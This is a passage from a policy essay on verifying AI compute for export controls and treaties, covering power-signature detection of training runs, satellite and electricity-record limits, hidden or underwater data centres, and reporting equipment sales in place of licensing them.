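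*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without one. An operator could hide training in up to 73 percent of the recordings by varying the work in each cycle to an extreme degree, but the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, varying the work this way also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

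These results come from a model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other loads with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Their main simulation assumes that the swings reach the meter undamped, but many operators now install batteries and capacitors to smooth them.

Sensors placed much closer to the chip have been tested with real measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip and trained a detector on permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing forbidden training. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the "permitted" work,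 the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

Both methods work only if the site's owner or its electricity supplier accepts a meter. They could plausibly do so under a treaty, where a state agrees to inspection in return for the right to inspect others, but they are very unlikely to do so for American officials looking for smuggled chips in China.

### Small, hidden and rented sites

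Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests mainly on one image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

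The November 2026 remote-access rule applies from about one megawatt of H200s, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Smuggled chips could also be split among sites below the detection limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would fit into 132 sites of that size. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to train one model across many such sites at an acceptable extra cost.

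Electricity records have similar problems. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Investigators also need the utility to share its records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Turbines are visible from above, but they can be some distance from the chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis site across the state border in Mississippi.

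Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could also hide a large data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power plant. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. They found that heat sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much harder to conceal, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and other countries can track them. The three researchers think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised factory.

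Hiding a site also involves more suppliers and workers, any of whom might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to stronger methods, such as whistleblower programmes and sensors attached to chips. They consider the supplements too easy to evade on their own. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about combining imperfect methods, since one method may catch a site that another misses. For example, customs records could show a surge in chip imports to a region but would miss chips made locally.

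Inspectors who visit a suspected site can look for the chips directly, but they need the host country's permission. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule requiring states to declare every data centre above, say, 5 megawatts would cover some that run classified government networks. Most inspections would also find no AI chips, because more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to non-AI work when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The two would rather track the chips from the factory.

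Satellite images don't show who is using a building. Even for sites it has studied closely, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company rents the chips, because the contracts are secret. A Chinese company that remotely rents chips in Malaysia to train a model leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a local bank. Only the operator's records would show who the customer is, so governments would have to require operators to report their customers.

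### Reporting sales instead of licensing them

Governments could require similar reports from equipment sellers. A company selling a large turbine, a substation transformer or liquid-cooling units for a data centre would report the buyer, site and capacity to its government, but would not need permission to sell. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches, but reporting would probably take much less work than licensing the same equipment. If an official spent ten minutes on each report, 10,000 reports would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year, compared with about 57 working years for the same number of licence applications. Investigating suspicious reports would take additional time.

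Exporters would save more than the government, because a report need not delay a sale. Some buyers would still object to having their details passed to a foreign government, and could buy Chinese equipment instead.

Allies would probably accept reporting more readily than licensing, since their main complaint about the MATCH Act is lost revenue. CoCom's International List III, under which members reported sales but needed no permission, is a precedent. But reporting depends on governments being candid, and France was not candid about its metal-forming presses. Allies might also hesitate to share their companies' customer lists with Washington, and some might need new laws to collect the information.

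Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H200s. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting to be workable, but nobody tested the reports against a company that was trying to hide something. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed building on the order with detailed usage reports from the largest data centres, and eventually inspections to check them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposed tracking critical components from factory to user.

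Equipment reports would be most useful outside China, because Beijing has no reason to share Chinese suppliers' sales records. In Southeast Asia, officials could compare the equipment suppliers report with the chips an operator has declared. A site with 20,000 H200s needs about 30 megawatts. If suppliers had sold it cooling units for 100 megawatts, the operator might be planning to expand or have undeclared chips, so an inspector would have good reason to visit.

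CoCom's members could rarely check on a machine after delivery, but a large data centre gives off heat for as long as it runs, so a government can check on it every month without the owner's consent. How officials can respond to a violation depends on where the site is. If they found smuggled chips in a Malaysian data centre, they could refuse the operator further chips or ask Malaysia to disconnect the site from the grid. If the same chips were in China, refusing further chips would do little because the buyer was already relying on smugglers, and Beijing would have no reason to disconnect the site.
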